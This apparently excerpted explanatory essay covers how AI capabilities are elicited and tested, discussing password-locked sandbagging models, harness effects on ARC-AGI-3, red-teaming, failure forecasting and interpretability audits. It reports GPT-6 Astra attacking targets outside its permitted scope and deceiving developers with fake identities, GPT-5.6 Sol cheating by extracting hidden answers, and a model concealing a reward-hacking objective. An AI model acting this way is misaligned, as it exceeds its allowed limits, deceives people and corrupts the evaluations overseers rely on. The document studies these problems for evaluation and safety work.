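Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so nobody can say what share of it a testing method has recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Testers can then measure how close they get, without the password, to the score the model reaches with it.

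The researchers locked models in this way on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one subject could even unlock abilities locked with a different password.

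Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often far worse than they did with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Testers can face the same problem, because expert solutions may not exist for tasks that are dangerous or beyond human ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this problem weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

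They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the locked model's initial visible performance was good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated rarely produced a correct solution. It failed when the locked model produced random text, because training can't reward an answer that never appears. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and the tester can run only 10,000, the chance of seeing even one success is about 1%.

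Hofstätter and colleagues tested more methods and a tougher password lock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). The tougher lock, called *circuit-breaking*, trains the model so that both its internal activity and its answers change when the password is missing. The methods included activation steering, in which the tester alters the numbers passing through the network while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in these tests, but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

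Le and colleagues found that the verdict on steering depended on how the tester steers. They compared a model's internal activity in its locked and unlocked states, and measured both along the direction in which they differ most on average. In one small model, the locked state had a value of about −28 and the unlocked state about +68. The ability stayed hidden until the value had moved about 61% of the way:

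−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31

Setting the value to 0 fell short of that threshold and recovered only about a quarter of the missing performance. A small push in the right direction would fail for the same reason. Setting the value to the one the unlocked model had, which Le and colleagues call reference-grafting, recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions across eleven models. It also worked on two of Hofstätter's own models, but recovered only 44% of the gap in a third and didn't restore coherent answers in a circuit-broken model.

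A real tester would have trouble repeating this, because Le and colleagues took the reference value for these locks from the model while the password was present. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. That study partly recovered the ability by writing the beginning of the model's response for it, then used the partly unlocked model as the reference. Le and colleagues say that a few examples of honest answers could also work, but this again assumes that the tester can get some.

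Researchers deliberately trained all of these models to switch an ability on or off. An ability that nobody deliberately hid might depend on context in far more complicated ways, and might be less prominent in the network than one the researchers had just trained. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may also be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of their own reasoning, for example after recognising a test. Its evidence comes from ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often sandbagging would escape detection.

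If a method can't recover an ability that researchers planted in a model, its failure to find an ability in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Recovering a planted ability is only modest evidence that the method would find a natural one.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions they take with the number humans needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse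 earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

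Better elicitation didn't require a bigger budget for Astra. With the adapter, it scored 34 points higher and cost less at the lowest setting than it did at the highest setting in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved open problems in mathematics but scored just 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled the company. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize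 ran both of the Astra tests.

Neither figure measures the weights alone, since weights can't play a game without some software around them. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under equal conditions and another to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. Mixing scores from the two misleads people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

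The 99.9% figure better reflects what someone could do with Astra. TNW notes that any developer can use the same API features, and a person planning to misuse a model has no reason to avoid them for the sake of a fairer comparison.

One objection is that the harness may solve the task instead of the model. Riegler and colleagues built a harness around a very small model, and the combined system found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the harness's handcrafted parts, the model found none that a crash test could confirm. Greenblatt's dictionary example suggests where to draw the line. Retained reasoning contains only what Astra worked out while playing, so it gives away nothing about the puzzle. A handwritten collection of common software flaws is closer to a dictionary. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair estimate of Astra's ability at these games, while 62.7% is what it could do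 with a poor memory.

Claude Opus 5 is a less certain case. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% in July, at only one effort setting because testing time was short. NVIDIA later claimed 100% for the same model inside its own agent system. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly as much with a harness that let the model search a log of its moves and run its own scripts, of which it wrote 734 across 25 games. Both companies were promoting their products, and the Strands test seems to have used the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on a partly private set. If the results hold up, much of the ability was already within reach of a model that looked weak in July, and the discovery lag was only weeks.

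### What published studies leave out

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the tester obtained it, and published studies seldom include this information. For the *Frontier Lag* audit, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to sort 112,303 records from a research database, covering papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

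Of the papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on, and only 21.2% of the full texts did. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any, and 18.4% gave the date of the tests. About 1.2% reported every setting that applied, although this rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

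The models were often out of date as well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best model available when the tests took place. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most papers gave no test date, so the auditors assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and the size of the lag depends on that assumption. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. Despite these lags, about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

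An unreported setting doesn't prove that the elicitation was weak. A team may have given its model tools and failed to mention them, and the auditors didn't rerun any tests to see whether the conclusions would change. They also tested whether papers with negative findings used models further behind the frontier, and found no reliable evidence that they did. But someone who reads that AI fails at a medical task often can't tell whether the paper tested a strong model with good tools or an old one with a bare prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Its core items are the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether the model used reasoning, which most papers could report in about two sentences.

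### Score, effort and the plateau

A single score also doesn't show how hard the testers tried. If they publish scores at several levels of effort, readers can see whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. Readers also need to know how the testers measured effort. Astra's runs in the Standard harness became cheaper as the reasoning effort setting rose from medium to maximum, so a graph of score against cost would slope the opposite way from a graph of score against reasoning effort. Testers could also measure effort by the number of attempts, the amount of text the model writes, or the hours that people spend improving prompts and tools. A useful report would list the methods in the order the testers tried them, with the gain from each, and name the obvious methods they left out.

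Testers can also measure their own skill on a locked model. Suppose they build a password-locked version of the model under test, which scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, and their methods raise the locked score to 50%. They have recovered

(50 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) = 60%

of an ability that they knew was there. That gives readers some idea of how much the same methods might miss on the real test, though a natural ability could be harder to find. It is also one reason for a developer to set a safety margin below a dangerous level of ability.

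A model's test score can level off well below what the model can do. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 21.1, 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points with successive increases in effort from low to maximum. If each further increase brought about three quarters of the previous gain, as the last one did, the score would never reach 75%. A tester with only those results could reasonably have concluded that the model was near its limit. But the same model scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting in the other harness. In the Standard harness, it lost its reasoning from earlier turns, and extra reasoning on each turn couldn't make up for that loss.

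In 2022 tests, text-davinci-002 improved even less. Going from two solved examples to eight raised its MultiArith score by a tenth of a point, to 33.8%. When the researchers wrote out the reasoning in those eight examples, it scored 93%.

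## What can red-teaming and repeated testing find, and what can they rule out?

Elicitation improves a model's score on a task chosen in advance. Red-teaming is a more open-ended search, in which people or other AI models attack a system to find harmful abilities and failures. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when it modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later adopted it. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but unsuccessful attacks can't rule one out, because a model can pass thousands of tests and still have a flaw that will show up every day once millions of people use it.

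### A red-teaming exercise from start to finish

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The first questions concern scope: which version of the model to attack, which safeguards to leave on, what harm the organisers are worried about and what will count as a success. In one narrow test in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before release, examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the permitted targets of a security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI ran the test inside a simulation and switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

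Testers need to write the instructions to the models as carefully as they set the scope. In an earlier AISI test, which reached real systems, the models had internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the models how they could and could not use that access.

Testers usually reach a model through its API with the safeguards on, so they learn what a member of the public could get out of the product. Experts sometimes get a version without safeguards and can learn what the model itself can do, which matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards.

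The choice of testers affects what they find. Some organisers pick experts in fields such as national security or medicine, some recruit crowdworkers or visitors to an event, and some use language models to write the attacks. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to risks where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder areas could go untested. Experts, who usually had more time, examined the risks they chose in more detail. Language models can write attacks in bulk, but the replies must then be judged, and the automatic judges in these exercises were trained on datasets that covered only certain kinds of offensive text.

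A useful test record includes every prompt and reply, the model's actions, its settings and the attempts that failed. Without the failed attempts, nobody can tell whether ten successes came from 20 tries or 20,000. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks from an exercise on an early version of Claude so that other developers could try them on their own models.

The developer can respond to a finding by retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting access or delaying the release. After a fix, it needs to try new attacks as well as repeat the ones that worked, because a model that now resists those exact prompts may still fail on slightly different ones. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to name the person in charge of each fix and say how they will check that it works.

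Fixed benchmarks are better for comparing models, because the success rates of different red teams are hard to compare. But red-teamers change their approach in response to what they see, so they can find a weakness that no benchmark question covers. They can also attack a whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on exercises at Microsoft, describes red-teaming as going beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone by imitating real attacks on complete systems. The two methods work well together, because a weakness that red-teamers find can become a benchmark question for every later model.

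### The missing standards

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that red-teaming was too vaguely defined for policymakers to rely on it as heavily as they did. A US executive order mentioned it eight times without specifying who should take part, what resources they should have or how they should report their findings. The researchers examined six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on these points. Only half of the organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers thought red-teaming could be valuable, but they argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

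Testers have since had more guidance. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards and a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025, and an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice. This guidance helps organisers run a careful exercise, but it doesn't oblige anyone to run one or publish the results. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that the practice still focuses too narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models, although red-teaming began as a broader way of questioning whether a proposed solution would work.

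### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The bound falls slowly compared with the number of people who use a popular model:

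| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

Now take a failure that occurs once in a million queries. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If 100 developers each ran 10,000 tests on such a model, about 99 of them would see nothing wrong. In 100 million uses, the failure would happen about 100 times. Those 100 failures would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but could be a catastrophe if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

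The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 100 prompts and makes 100 small variations of each, the 10,000 tests may provide little more information than 100 would, and the justified bound could be closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The tests must also resemble real use, and the tester must recognise failures. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass any number of tests and still fail in real use.

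The calculation is also little help against deliberate attackers, who don't send random queries and need only one method that works. The effort needed to find such a method is a more useful measure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that AISI's red-teamers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but not a well-funded group, and anyone who finds a method can share it.

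### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing, using a method developed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same query can produce 98 refusals and two harmful answers in 100 tries. The paper calls the share of harmful answers the query's *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test samples only one answer per query, so it usually can't distinguish a query with a probability of 2% from one with a probability of zero.

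Their method starts with a set of perhaps 1,000 queries. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability of each, keep the ten highest, and use them to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is a rough estimate of the worst query among n. The forecast uses the formula

−ln Q(n) = kn^(−c)

where k and c are positive constants fitted to the ten highest values. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores had the same form, with computing power in place of the number of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, which shows that such values often follow a regular pattern even when the rest of the data don't.

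Here is an example with invented numbers, in which −ln Q(n) halves every time n grows tenfold:

| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Worst query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

The worst query a developer found in a test of 1,000 would fail about one time in 50. The trend suggests that at least one query in 100,000 will fail more than a third of the time.

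Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true value were 0.1% or 10%. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error in a safety test, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones.

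Most of those results used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. They also tried multiple-choice questions whose options included seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and forecast how likely the worst of many system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) would make those choices. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

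A deployment can be risky even if each query carries little risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The method fits its forecast to only ten points, so one lucky or unlucky query can move the forecast a long way. The test queries must also come from the same mix as the real ones, but in practice that mix changes because attackers adapt to the model's replies and people find new uses for a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues did not study the effect of such changes. They could check forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Because they had to specify the behaviour in advance, the method can forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur but can't reveal an unknown kind.

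Testers could instead search directly for prompts that make a model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in real use and can miss common ones if testers try the wrong kinds of prompts.

### When models outgrow the tests

Ruling out an ability also requires tasks that are hard enough. METR tests AI systems on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then calculates a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate this horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In its May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable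 because few of its tasks are that long.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the estimate depended enormously on that choice:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
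|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cases of cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester excludes those five attempts. If the model cheats on all ten attempts, excluding them removes the task entirely. This happened with several of METR's most informative long tasks.

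None of the three treatments shows what Sol could have done without cheating, because a model that steals the answer may also have been able to work it out. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, basing this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. Its judgement that Sol could not fully automate AI research therefore rested on information outside its own test.

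AISI reached a similar limit in cybersecurity. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that only six tasks in its main set take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, partly to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their ability. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

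### What AISI found in 2026

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

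AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version's three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so luck alone could explain the difference. But the newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. As AISI notes, a developer can make a model considerably more capable without giving it a new name, so test results for an early version may not apply to the one people eventually use.

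These ranges had no active defenders, and AISI set out to build a harder one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above about 78%.

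The result is strong evidence of what the models can do under favourable conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, and that AISI's own review missed the mistake. A skilled review that finds no weakness may therefore have missed one.

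Irregular, another outside tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model left most of its medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in its top category. These challenges can require finding a new flaw in real software, so a perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean that Astra can break into every system.

The ranges measure capability, because AISI tells the models to attack, whereas its test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permitted targets measures propensity. Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. During these attacks, Astra created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated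 as approval. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI changed the instructions to restrict the permitted targets to a list of local systems.

The zero for GPT-5.5 may not mean that it attacks less often than Sol. The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and three attacks, respectively, in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, the same as Sol's observed rate. The difference between Astra and Sol is much too large to dismiss as chance.

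According to Help Net Security, AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of this result. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes its targets are real. Astra might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less freely if it suspects that someone is watching, so the test could err in either direction. AISI also knew what to look for, because similar incidents had already happened. It says that detecting kinds of failure that earlier models never showed is an urgent and open problem.

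### Time and access for outside testers

Outside testers have only as much time as the developer allows. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing by its staff and outside groups from months to days. Testing periods were still short in late 2026. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its release. That version's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so four days of continuous testing would allow about six attempts in sequence. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours, which would allow only two. AISI could fit in more attempts by running them in parallel, which would make the measured success rate more precise but wouldn't give testers time to study a surprising result and design a new test in response.

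Access can matter as much as time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), a guide to OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had accepted the same conditions when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

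METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, and that it understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers can reasonably trust what METR published, but another tester working under the same terms might be prevented from publishing some of its conclusions.

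Testers can't answer some questions through an API, however long they have. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to hide its misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. A test of the finished model can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that has learned to avoid detection. To tell them apart, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, including its training and monitoring.

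In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay on the pace of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and investigate incidents as they happen, instead of testing a finished version for a few days. Their independence would still depend on their contracts. Under the terms METR accepted, an embedded evaluator could discover a serious problem in a company's confidential records and have no right to tell the public.

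## Can developers explain a model's behaviour by looking inside it?

A test shows what a model did on the inputs a tester chose, but not the method it used, which determines what it will do on other inputs. Suppose two models both name the right state capital for 95% of the cities in a test. One works out which state a city is in and then recalls that state's capital. The other has memorised thousands of sentences that pair cities with capitals, so it will fail on towns that its training text seldom mentioned. A developer who could see which method a model used would know how far to trust its score.

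Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is the main attempt to explain a model's behaviour by looking inside it. Such explanations could also reveal abilities that nobody has tested. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) argues that developers who could look inside a model might be able to identify its dangerous knowledge and block jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time by trial.

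### Activations and features

When a model processes text, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. A developer can record all the activations, but they come without labels to show what they represent.

In image models, researchers found some units that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels. In language models, most units respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The likely reason is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own pattern across several units. In this invented example, two units represent three concepts:

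| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.0 | 0 |
| cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| anger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean cooking or anger, so a researcher can't interpret that unit by itself. The values of the two units together identify the concept. If the text is about French cooking, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the researcher has to work out which concepts produced the sum.

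Researchers study a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite them as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection. They label each pattern, called a feature, by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can check a label by strengthening the feature and seeing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

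According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that guess is right, the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for following the steps in between, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

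The researchers replaced part of the model with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so they added a correction that they couldn't interpret. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. They then calculated how strongly each active feature promoted later features and the final answer, and drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph, leaving out features that contributed little.

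For one prompt, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", so the substitute seemed to take two steps.

The researchers tested whether the original model took the same steps by changing its activations directly. Weakening the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, while weakening the features for naming a capital made it give words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference.

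The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both working out the answer and using a shortcut. Even a correct explanation of this answer doesn't show how often the model could answer correctly without the shortcut, so it isn't enough to predict how the model would do on a whole test about less familiar cities.

### How much can the methods explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, on prompts they had chosen, so it doesn't mean they could explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Even in the successful examples, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

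The work is also slow. An experienced researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, plus time for follow-up experiments. At one hour each, 10,000 prompts would take one person about five years of full-time work, and finding a failure that occurs once in a million uses could require many more prompts.

The researchers warned that finding no problem would provide only a "very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a method finds such mechanisms a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

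(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

A method that found 95% of such mechanisms would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a method misses them before they can be much reassured when it finds none.

A newer method reads a different part of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at that point in the text and later:

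J = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer)

Here h is the set of activations at one point in the text. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts to separate the model's general readiness to mention something from what it is about to write in one particular text. Multiplying a model's current activations by J and converting the result into a score for each token gives a ranked list of words. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

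The lists often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one case, they indicated a protein's function when the model had read only its raw sequence. In principle, a developer could discover an untested ability this way while the model was doing something else. But each entry is a single token, the list doesn't show how the concepts relate, and the researchers couldn't make sense of some lists.

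The patterns that the lens reads accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random patterns would explain, but some tasks depend heavily on them. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these patterns, the model still did well at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. On questions that need two steps of reasoning, its accuracy fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not rely on these patterns.

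### Blind audits

Researchers can estimate how often a method misses problems by planting one and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the trained model added chocolate to recipes. It also concealed its objective from users.

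Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. But they also had the training data, so the result shows the value of deep access more clearly than that of interpretability.

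Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its lists even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never did in a comparison model without the objective. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and which words to count. An auditor who didn't know these things would have seen the two words among ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and might have overlooked them.

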